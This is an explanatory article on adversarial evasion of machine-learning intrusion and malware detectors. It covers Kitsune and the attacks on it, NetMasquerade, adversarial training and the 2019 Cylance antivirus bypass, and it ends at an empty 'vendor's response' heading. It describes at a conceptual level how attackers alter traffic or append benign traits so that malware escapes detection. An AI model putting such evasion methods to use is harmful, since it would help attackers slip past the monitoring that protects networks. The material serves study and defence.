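# Adversarial attacks on deep-learning intrusion and malware detection, and the defences against them

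## How learning-based detectors work and what it means to evade one

An adversarial attack on a security model changes malicious traffic or a malicious program so that the model misjudges it. These models are used in several kinds of product. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or computer for malicious activity, and a network IDS (NIDS) watches traffic. A malware classifier is a trained model that scores a program as malicious or benign. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is commercial software that monitors computers for malicious behaviour and can block it. Many of these products now rely on models trained on examples, including deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple numerical units.

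### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

Automated intrusion detection dates from about 1980. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies that early researchers used. In signature detection, people specify in advance a recognisable mark of bad behaviour, such as a sequence of bytes, and the software searches for it. In anomaly detection, the software builds a statistical picture of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it.

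Signature-based detectors raise few false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody has yet described. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that signatures quickly become outdated as attackers change their methods. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks, but they raise more false alarms because a great deal of unusual behaviour is innocent. Axelsson also mentioned that an attacker might gradually train such a system to treat his activity as normal.

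Most malware classifiers use supervised classification, which starts from examples labelled malicious or benign. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns a boundary between malicious and benign examples without anyone specifying a pattern to search for, and it will often classify a new variant of a familiar attack correctly. Engineers used to choose which properties of the traffic to measure, but a deep network can derive useful properties from the data during training. Ennaji and colleagues give this as a main reason for deep learning's strong results.

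### From a file to an alarm

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a malware detector whose steps are easy to follow. Given a Windows program, a feature extractor reads the file without running it and outputs 2,568 numbers, called features. These include the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, counts of certain text patterns, entries from the file's header and details of its digital signature. A model then turns the features into a single score. The model here is a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests and adds a small amount to the score, but a deep network could do the same job. If the score is above a threshold, the software raises an alarm or blocks the file.

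Detection works in much the same way for network traffic. A typical NIDS groups packets into flows, each of which is one exchange between two machines, and computes features such as the duration, packet count, bytes sent each way and protocol. A model then scores the flow, and the NIDS raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

The operator has to choose the detector's threshold, because training does not determine it, and the choice trades false positives against missed malicious inputs. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. Joyce and colleagues tested their model on 303,000 benign and 303,000 malicious files, all newer than the training data. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, the model caught 94.48% of the malware. It flagged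 about 3,000 benign files and missed about 16,700 malicious ones.

A detection rate or a false alarm rate on its own is nearly worthless, because anyone can improve it by moving the threshold. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) therefore calls for both rates to come from the same detector, decision rule and test set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for industrial control systems, warns that if researchers pick the threshold after seeing the test data, the published figures may reflect the design of the test more than the quality of the detector.

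Joyce and colleagues took their files from VirusTotal, which scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the cases in between. A model trained on these labels learns the eventual consensus of the antivirus industry, and its test set contains no files on which that consensus is weak.

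They did set aside one hard group, 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. The detector's score on a measure that combines precision and detection over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on this one. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the measure falls as malware gets rarer, and malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of this one. Rarity cannot explain all of it, though, because the detector scored 0.899 on a test where malware was rarer still, which used another 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training data.

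### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an FPR of 1% can produce far more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. For example, if a network carries one million flows a day and 100 are malicious, a detector with a detection rate of 99% and an FPR of 1% would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones from the 999,900 benign flows. An analyst who opens an alarm at random would have about a 1% chance of finding an attack.

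The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, and *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and π is the share of all inputs that are malicious. In the example, π is 0.0001 and precision is 0.98%.

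People who judge a test by its accuracy tend to ignore π, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated its effect on intrusion detection with a hypothetical small installation that has a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. The detection rate hardly matters by comparison. On the million-flow network, raising it from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm a day, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% removes about 9,900 false ones.

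Real networks can be far busier. The test network in the neuro-symbolic study carried 340 flows a second, or nearly 30 million a day. One of the study's neural networks was 99.56% accurate on a public dataset, with an FPR of 0.56%. If that FPR held on a live network this busy, where almost all traffic is benign, the detector would raise about two false alerts every second.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing institute between 2018 and 2022. Its nine staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Most of the others were not mistakes. About 49% of alerts were "benign triggers", meaning that the rule matched correctly but the behaviour had an innocent explanation, and at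 least 27% were attacks that failed. That may be why security staff interviewed in earlier research were worried about the volume of alerts but fairly relaxed about false positives as such. Some attacks also went unseen, as four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. All these alerts came from human-written rules at a single, unusually open network, so the figures do not measure how trained models perform.

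Human review helps, but it also has limits. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European operations centre six cases built from real alarms. The analysts told true alarms from false in 83% of their answers, but identified the actual cause in only 39% of their explanations.

Operators therefore set strict thresholds. Many malware detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%, according to Joyce and colleagues. Suppose that on the million-flow network a higher threshold lowers the FPR to 0.01% and the detection rate to 80%. The day's list now has 80 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which a small team can work through. But 20 malicious flows pass without any effort by the attacker, and the other 80 need a smaller drop in score to evade detection than they did before. A malicious input can still look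 suspicious to the detector and evade it, as long as its score is below the threshold.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that an already trained model classifies it as benign, while preserving the input's malicious function. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Evasion of intrusion detection is older than deep learning. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested four popular intrusion detection products that passively read network traffic and found all of them vulnerable.

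In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns the wrong behaviour, as Axelsson feared for anomaly detectors. The American standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. Some attacks need both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the inputs meant to evade detection.

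Evasion studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and a success rate means little without that assumption. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but the setting shows how a detector performs in the worst case. In a black-box setting, the attacker can see only the model's outputs. These may include the score, which the attacker can use to tell whether a change has helped a little. In the harder label-only setting, the attacker sees only "blocked" or "allowed". Gray-box settings fall between these extremes, and the attacker might know the features but not the parameters. That assumption is natural in security because developers often build on published feature sets.

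An attacker without access to the detector's model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, and build an attack against that instead. The attack may then transfer, meaning that it also works against the real detector, partly because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them. It asks for adaptive attacks in every evaluation.

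The usual result of such a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked malicious inputs that escape detection. Its denominator varies from study to study. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attack on all 1,000 lets 450 of those 900 escape detection, while the 100 that it had missed remain undetected. The ASR is 50% over the 900 files originally caught, but 55% over all 1,000, because the second figure includes the 100 files that the detector missed without any attack.

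### Feature space and problem space

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned images, where an attacker can change the pixels directly and the result is still an image. Programs and network traffic are harder to change without breaking them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalises this difference by distinguishing the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or packets, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector computes from them. A feature mapping φ takes each object z to its list of numbers x, so that φ(z) = x.

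For software, this mapping generally has no inverse. Many different programs can share one list of numbers, and many lists correspond to no program at all. An attacker can easily calculate that a file would pass as benign if features 12 and 300 were slightly lower, but finding a program with exactly those values is harder. Pierazzi and colleagues call this task the inverse feature-mapping problem. Features also depend on one another, so a change to a program that shifts one number in the desired direction will usually change others, which may push the score back up.

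Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a study of real objects has to specify:

- which changes the attacker is able to make at all;
- which behaviour must survive the changes, and which tests check that it has;
- whether the result would look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- whether it would survive ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

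The tests in the second item are necessary because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. These requirements limit what an attacker can change, but they don't prevent evasion. In the same paper, altered Android apps evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a hardened version of it.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attack algorithms against a neural network for intrusion detection, then checked whether the altered records obeyed basic rules of network traffic. For example, a record cannot belong to two transport protocols at once, and the service it names must run over its protocol. For the worst algorithm, 80.3% of the adversarial examples broke the rules. When the researchers kept only the valid examples, the measured severity of most of the attacks fell by between 52% and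 almost 100%.

The exact percentages come from NSL-KDD, an old dataset, and should not be applied to modern networks. The check was also lenient because it covered only the numbers in each record, so a record could pass even if no sequence of packets that an attacker could send would produce it. A high attack success rate (ASR) in feature space is stronger evidence about the model's decision boundary than about what an attacker could do to the product.

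### Why many small changes add up

A model with excellent test results can fail on an input that has barely changed. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that this happens because small changes to many features add up. For example, a model might multiply each feature by a weight and sum the results. If there are 100 features, each with weight 1, shifting every feature by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 100 × 1 × 0.05 = 5. An input that was 3 points above the threshold would then be 2 points below it.

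In general the score moves by εmn, where ε is the size of each shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features. The total therefore grows with n, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. The shifts add up because they all push the score the same way. If the 100 shifts were randomly up or down, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.5. This is why a detector can tolerate ordinary noise and still be evaded by a deliberate change of the same size.

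Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. The argument also applies to malware, with the important difference that n counts only the features the attacker can change independently and without breaking the program. If only 10 of the 100 features are free, the same small shifts lower the score by 0.5 and the input stays above the detection threshold.

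A deep network's gradient at a given input is a list of slopes, one per feature, showing how fast the model's error grows as that feature changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses these slopes to take many small steps towards greater error, and after each step it brings the input back within a fixed limit on the total change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the standard laboratory test. It is a white-box test in feature space, so the inputs it finds may not correspond to working programs. It also doesn't apply directly to decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and have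 no useful slope.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to catch them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is the list of features of one input, and y is its correct label, malicious or benign. Such pairs come from the distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over D. The model has parameters θ. The attacker makes a change δ from the set S of allowed changes. The loss L is large when the model's output is far from the correct label.

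In the formula, the inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The outer "min" represents the defender, who chooses parameters to make the average of those worst cases as small as possible. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, attacking the current model with PGD or a similar method and then training it on the altered inputs.

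The early results on adversarial training came from images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples from a simple one-step attack, which cut its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and, under their strongest attacks, reached 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on small colour photographs. For malware, the benefit depends on how closely the attacks used in training resemble those the detector later faces.

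The formula shows that dependence through S. If the loss is small for every change in S, the model resists every attack in S, but there is no guarantee for changes outside it. For images, S is usually a limit on how far each pixel may move. For malware, S would naturally be all the changes that leave a working program, but nobody knows how to express that set as a range of numbers. Real attacks fall outside S if it is too small, and the model uses capacity on inputs that cannot exist if it is too large. NIST also lists lower accuracy on ordinary inputs among the known drawbacks of adversarial training.

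PGD searches S for the worst change but does not prove that it has found it, so a model that withstands PGD may still have undiscovered weaknesses even inside S. Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the model's decision, but that limit still has to be the right one.

Another common defence is the ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one decision, for example by a vote or an average. The idea is that an input altered to fool one model will not fool the rest. Adding more models helps little if they share the same weaknesses, because attacks on one then tend to transfer to the others.

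All these defences are subject to concept drift, the change in malware and benign software over time that makes an old model less accurate. New versions of ordinary programs and new malware families are enough to cause it, even if no attacker is targeting the model. The effect can be slight over short periods. The detector of Joyce and colleagues did well on files from the 12 weeks after its training data ended, but had more trouble with malware families that were new in those weeks. Drift and evasion both lead to missed malware, so a falling detection rate alone doesn't show that anyone is attacking the model. To separate the two, researchers have to run the same detector on unaltered malware from the same period.

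## Kitsune and other network traffic detectors under attack, 2018 to 2026

Kitsune is a network intrusion detector that researchers at Ben-Gurion University presented in 2018. It is small enough to run on a cheap router and learns without labelled examples of attacks. Three later groups attacked it. The first let the attacker set the model's numerical inputs directly. The second required the attacker to use real packets, and the third also gave the attacker almost no knowledge of the detector.

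### How Kitsune works

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector designed to train on the router itself. A router has too little memory to store its traffic, which may reach millions of packets an hour, and nobody labels it. Kitsune therefore treats all traffic during a training period as normal. It updates its model once for each packet, then discards the packet. After training, it raises an alert when traffic differs too much from the normal pattern.

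A single packet is often not enough to identify an attack, because a request to open a connection looks the same whether it comes from a customer or is one of millions in a flood. For every packet, Kitsune therefore computes 115 statistics about the size, number and timing of recent packets from the same sender and between the same two machines. None of them depends on the packet's contents. They consist of 23 basic statistics, each calculated over five time spans from a tenth of a second to a minute.

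To avoid storing old packets, Kitsune keeps running totals that fade with time. When a packet of size x arrives, Δt seconds after the previous one, it updates a weighted count w and a weighted sum s:

$$w \leftarrow 2^{-\lambda \Delta t}\,w + 1, \qquad s \leftarrow 2^{-\lambda \Delta t}\,s + x$$

The recent average size is s/w, and λ determines how fast a packet's weight decays. With λ = 1, the weight halves every second. If a 1,000-byte packet arrives and a 100-byte packet follows one second later, w is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and s is 500 + 100 = 600. The recent average is then 400 bytes, compared with an ordinary mean of 550.

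The statistics go to autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce their own input. The middle layer has fewer units than there are inputs, so the network can't simply pass every number through. It has to compress the input and then rebuild it, which it can do well only by using regularities in the training data.

Suppose that two features always have equal values in normal traffic. One number in the middle layer is then enough for both, and the input (0.6, 0.6) comes out as (0.6, 0.6). If an attack produces (0.9, 0.1), the same network might output (0.5, 0.5). Neither 0.9 nor 0.1 has to be unusual by itself, but the combination breaks the pattern. Kitsune measures the failure as the root mean squared error between the input x and the output y over n features:

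$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

In the example this reconstruction error is 0 for the normal input and 0.4 for the attack.

During training, Kitsune sorts its 115 statistics into small groups whose members rise and fall together, and gives each group its own autoencoder. The reconstruction errors from these autoencoders go to a final autoencoder, which has learned how large the errors normally are and which of them tend to occur together. Its own reconstruction error is the alarm score. The simplest threshold is the highest score from the training period, which the operator can multiply by a safety factor.

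The groups are meant to make Kitsune faster. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it handled about 5,400 packets a second with 35 small autoencoders and about 1,000 with one large autoencoder. Kitsune is an ensemble because it combines many autoencoders, but this design was not meant as a defence against adversarial attacks.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras, which they attacked in eight ways, including floods, a wiretap and the insertion of recorded video into a live stream. For a ninth test, they infected a camera on a separate Wi-Fi network with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. At false positive rates of zero and 0.1% of benign packets, Kitsune did about as well as, and sometimes better than, two algorithms that could store all the training data and go over it repeatedly. Even the 0.1% rate would be noisy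 in practice, because each camera sent between 195 and 350 packets a second and would therefore trigger a false alert every three to five seconds.

The researchers warned mainly about adversaries present during training. If an attacker is already on the network when Kitsune starts to learn, it learns to treat the attacker's traffic as normal. For networks where this is a serious concern, they recommended running a signature-based detector alongside Kitsune. They did not test whether an attacker could evade Kitsune after it had trained on clean traffic.

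### Altering the features

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, rebuilt Kitsune's neural network in standard machine-learning software and gave the attacker the easiest possible task, with full knowledge of the model and direct control of its input features. Four standard algorithms each altered the same 1,000 records from the Mirai data, and all four succeeded every time. The algorithm that changed the fewest features altered an average of 1.21 per record according to the results table, or 1.38 according to the abstract.

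The algorithm that changed the fewest features still made large changes. The model rescales each feature so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values from training. On that scale, the algorithm's largest change to a record averaged 4.49, more than four times the training range.

It is also unclear whether this was a test of evasion. Clements and colleagues define an "integrity" attack as one that gets malicious traffic past the detector, and they report the perfect results under that heading. But they describe starting from benign records, which would make it a test of causing false alarms. The results fit that reading, because one extremely abnormal value is enough to make a harmless record look anomalous.

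They report a second test under the heading of false alarms, using the 1,000 records with scores closest to the threshold. Two of the algorithms still succeeded every time, but a third succeeded only 4% of the time and the fourth never did. Among those that succeeded, the algorithm that changed the fewest features changed 8.74 on average. If the two headings are swapped, this harder test measured evasion. The model was vulnerable to both false alarms and evasion, but the figure of one or two features is weak evidence of how little an attacker has to change to evade it.

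Clements and colleagues acknowledged that a change to the features does not translate directly into a change to the traffic, and that they had not considered its effect on the target machine. This gap is serious for Kitsune because it adds each packet to running totals over five time spans, so altering a single packet can shift dozens of the 115 statistics for that packet and later ones.

### Altering the traffic

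Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, altered the packets themselves. Their attacker could not see the detector's scores or decisions and could make only limited changes. The attacker knew which features the detector computed in the gray-box version, but not in the strictest black-box version.

The researchers used six sets of recorded traffic, each with 10,000 to 20,000 test packets. Three came from the Kitsune recordings and three from the public CIC-IDS2017 dataset. The table gives the share of originally detected packets that Kitsune missed after the attack.

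| Malicious traffic | Attacker knows the features | Attacker does not know the features |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (random commands to find flaws) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The distributed flood was the hardest to hide because its original anomaly score was many orders of magnitude above the others. The adversarial attack cut that score by more than 99.99%, but Kitsune still caught 44% of the packets it had caught before, since a score that starts high enough can stay above the detection threshold even after such a large reduction.

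Working with packets also let Han and colleagues check that the altered attacks still did harm. They replayed the original and altered traffic against virtual machines. The altered Mirai traffic, for example, found all eight open devices that the original had found. Every attack kept its final effect, although the floods lost some bandwidth, within the limits of the attacker's budget.

Altering traffic instead of features therefore made the threat more credible but lowered the success rates. An attacker who could set the model's input features to any values had succeeded every time, while one who had to send working packets succeeded between 33% and 99% of the time. The second attacker also needed far less knowledge of the detector. An earlier traffic-altering attack that could use the detector's scores did worse in every comparison, with 95% against 99% on the Mirai packets, so a white-box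 attack can fall well short of the worst case. Even random alteration got 63% of the Mirai packets past Kitsune, so part of Kitsune's weakness had little to do with adversarial machine learning.

Han and colleagues combined six models with two sets of features, and the evasion rate on Mirai traffic ranged from 31% to 99% across the 12 combinations. Kitsune was nearly the best at detection but had the highest evasion rate. When its neural network used statistics about whole flows instead of individual packets, evasion fell from 99% to 39%. Some of that difference may come from the attack, which worked packet by packet and so was better suited to the original features. The way Kitsune groups its features may also have helped the attacker, because the tenth of the features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups.

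Han and colleagues proposed removing weak features as a defence. They measured how strongly the attack manipulated each feature and dropped the most manipulated fifth. This reduced evasion by more than 50% in most cases, and the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, changed by no more than 5%. However, they used the same attack to identify the weak features and to measure the improvement, so an attacker who targeted the remaining features might evade detection more often.

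Adversarial training had only a small and unstable effect. Han and colleagues explain that it does not stop an attacker from exploiting vulnerable features while altering the traffic. The training examples may also have mattered, because they differed somewhat from the inputs the models later faced. Han and colleagues retrained the models on the lists of features that the attack was aiming for, but an attacker who has to send real packets can usually only approximate those lists.

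### NetMasquerade

Eight years after Kitsune appeared at the security conference NDSS, the same conference published NetMasquerade, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. The attacker sees the detector's labels but not its scores, and knows nothing about its model, features or training data.

Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on 12 kinds of malicious traffic: two kinds of scanning, two floods, four botnets and four types of encrypted web attack. They calculated ASR as a share of all malicious flows, including those the detectors had missed before the attack. For comparison, they ran the earlier attack by Han and colleagues on the same traffic, always using Kitsune's features, which were the wrong ones for the other five detectors.

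| Detector | What it uses | Average ASR, NetMasquerade | Average ASR, attack by Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Frequency patterns in flows, mostly with clustering | 98.8% | 58.3% |
| FlowLens | Distributions of packet features, with decision trees | 97.2% | 40.2% |
| NetBeacon | Flow statistics, with decision trees | 98.1% | 48.5% |
| Recurrent neural network | Sequences of packet sizes and delays | 97.8% | 27.0% |
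| CICFlowMeter with a neural network | More than 80 flow statistics | 96.3% | 33.7% |
| Kitsune | Per-packet statistics, with autoencoders | 91.8% | 80.2% |

Liu and colleagues report a success rate of over 96.65% in 80 scenarios, but their results table covers 72 pairings of detector and traffic, and the average of its six rows is 96.65%. The figure for Kitsune is 0.918 in the table but 0.991 in the text. The table's figure is correct because it is the average of the 12 individual Kitsune results and the overall average depends on it.

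The older attack's drop in the last column, from 80% on Kitsune to between 27% and 58% elsewhere, shows how much it relied on knowing the features. NetMasquerade has no such drop, but the older attack did better on scanning traffic against Kitsune, reaching 97.6% compared with NetMasquerade's 90.5%. Spam was generally the hardest traffic to disguise and produced NetMasquerade's lowest result, 74.8% against the neural network with CICFlowMeter's statistics.

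Flows that the detectors would have missed anyway can explain little of the result. In many pairings a random alteration succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the detector was catching almost everything before NetMasquerade altered the traffic. The thresholds also favoured the defender, because the stricter ones that operators use in practice are easier to evade. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on data that, for most of the detectors, was roughly half benign and half malicious.

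### What "hard to detect" means

Liu and colleagues describe NetMasquerade as stealthy because it makes few changes, with at most ten modification steps per flow, and barely shifts the overall traffic statistics. They compared the bandwidth distributions of two floods before and after the attack using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, and found values of 0.009 and 0.013. A divergence of 0.013 is roughly that between a fair coin and one that lands heads about 58% of the time.

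This comparison is between the altered flood and the original flood, not benign traffic. It is good evidence that the flood kept its force and that the changes did not make its bandwidth obviously unusual, but weaker evidence that a defender who had studied altered flows could not recognise them. Liu and colleagues leave the obvious test, retraining a detector on the altered traffic, for future work.

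That retraining is the first of their three guidelines for sturdier detectors. They argue that adversarial training should use altered traffic, because a small change to packets can shift the features further than feature-space training covers. For the same reason, they suggest that the limits of certified robustness should be defined in terms of traffic, such as a number of packets. BARS, the certified defence they tested, had its limits in feature space and failed to stop NetMasquerade.

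Their third suggestion is to vary the model at random while it runs, so that the attacker has no fixed decision boundary to work against. A little randomness may not be enough, because when the researchers made 5% of the attacker's feedback wrong, the attack's average success fell by only 0.063, and even at 30% the attack did not collapse. Random errors in feedback are not quite the same as a randomly varying model, though, so this defence still needs its own test.

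### Recordings, packet contents and feedback

The NetMasquerade study took all its malicious traffic from existing recordings and attacked no live system. Five of the 12 kinds of malicious traffic came from the Kitsune recordings of 2018. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examines one of these, the Mirai recording, which covers 119 minutes on a network of three PCs and nine other devices. A boxplot method, a simple statistical rule for finding outliers, beat Kitsune on this recording at low false-positive rates. If such a simple rule is enough, the recording is a poor test of whether a detector can recognise subtle attacks, and evading detectors on it may be weak evidence of what would happen on busier networks.

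The botnet tests are also weak because the original recordings contained almost no benign traffic, so Liu and colleagues added some from an internet backbone in 2023. A detector trained on this mixture could partly learn to tell the two networks apart instead of learning what botnets do. An attacker might then evade it by removing differences that would not exist on a real network.

Liu and colleagues also give less evidence than Han and colleagues that the altered attacks still worked. Han and colleagues replayed all six of their traffic sets and checked the effect of each. Liu and colleagues measured bandwidth for the two floods, which is the right test for a flood, but report no comparable measurement for the botnets or web attacks.

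None of the six detectors reads packet contents. This is common in current designs, since encryption hides the contents of much traffic. But many organisations run several kinds of detector, so an altered flow that evades Kitsune could still match a signature or trigger an alarm on the target computer. Han and colleagues conceded that their attack does not work against a system that also inspects contents. They expected that an attacker could overcome this by combining methods, but did not test it.

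NetMasquerade also depends on feedback from the detector. Liu and colleagues assume that the detector sits in the path of the traffic and drops or slows whatever it classifies as malicious, and that the attacker can find out when this happens. Some products work this way, but Kitsune in its original form only logs an alert for the network's owner. The 91.8% for Kitsune therefore applies to its model inside a blocking product. If the detector raised alerts silently, the attacker would lack the feedback that the method requires. The attacker would also have less time if the operator retrained the model often, because the method relies on the decision boundary staying fixed.

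### Robustness testing in 2026

Researchers still often test feature changes without building traffic that would produce them. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) limits each change to a tenth of the feature's normalised scale, far less than Clements and colleagues allowed. Such changes could plausibly correspond to modest adjustments in packet timing, size or number, but the study leaves to future work the question of whether real traffic could produce them.

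Newer detector designs have had even less scrutiny. Graph-based detectors represent a network as machines and the connections between them, and look for unusual patterns in those connections. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that the original evaluations of the systems it examines used only clean traffic. The researchers applied a known evasion attack only to connections the detectors had already flagged, so that connections the detectors had missed without the attack would not count as successes. Results varied by system and dataset. The researchers could not run the attack on some systems with the released software, and they caution against counting those systems as robust.

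## The 2019 bypass of Cylance antivirus and the public evasion contests

The attacks on Kitsune and the other network detectors took place in laboratories. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, showed that malware could evade a commercial product, the endpoint antivirus CylancePROTECT. BlackBerry had bought its maker, Cylance, that year for $1.4 billion.

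### What the model did and what the researchers found

CylancePROTECT relied mainly on a neural network that scored each program from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (benign). Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the model used about four million features, had been trained on about a billion files, and was retrained roughly every six months. The product's main selling point was that it could catch previously unseen malware. In a test that Cylance commissioned, a 2015 version detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

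Ashkenazy and Zini bought a copy of the Cylance antivirus and spent about a week on the whole project, including working out how the model weighed its features. They found that the model gave too much weight to traits of trusted software, so adding those traits to a malicious file could give it a benign score without changing its malicious code. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

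The researchers first tested the top ten malware programs on an industry list for May 2019, and all ten passed as benign. They then tested 384 more malicious files. "Close to 90%" of these passed, according to the researchers' own account, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Vice reported about 84%, or about 323 files, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reported over 83%.

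The product could have missed only a few of these files before the change. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average score was −0.92 before the change and 0.63 after it. With an average of −0.92, at most 8% of the files could have had positive scores before the change.

Cylance's internal tests produced a lower success rate of 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which publishes notes on software flaws, thought the difference mattered little, because an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Using the flaw took almost no skill, although finding it had taken close study of the product.

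### Why one flaw served for many files

A classifier learns some patterns from its training data that have nothing to do with whether a program does harm. If trusted programs tend to share a trait, the model will rate any file with that trait as more likely to be safe.

A simple additive detector shows why this can help many files at once. Suppose it adds points for suspicious traits, subtracts points for traits common in benign software, and raises an alarm at any total above 5. A malicious file with 9 points triggers the alarm, but adding benign traits worth −8 lowers its total to 1 and it passes. The same traits would hide any other file with an original total of 13 or less, so the attacker has to find them only once. Removing one signature from one piece of malware does nothing for malware that other signatures catch. A neural network is not purely additive, so the same traits shift different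 files' scores by different amounts, which would explain why some of the 384 files were still detected.

Cylance's good result on future malware doesn't contradict this failure. Malware that appears a year later is new to the model, but its author usually hasn't designed it to exploit the model's mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to stop benign traits from lowering the score. A monotonic model does this because increasing any feature can only raise the malware score or leave it unchanged. In *Against All Odds*, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) used such a model as one part of a larger defence, but noted that monotonic models generally detect less malware. Benign traits help a model recognise harmless programs that look suspicious in other ways. Without them, the operator has to tolerate more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more malware.

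Cylance faced the same trade-off. Ashkenazy told Vice that the bias existed because Cylance had been getting false positives on the trusted programs, and he doubted that the company could retrain the model without losing accuracy. Permeh expected a quicker fix, but conceded that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of the traits it had learned from benign files.

### The vendor's response

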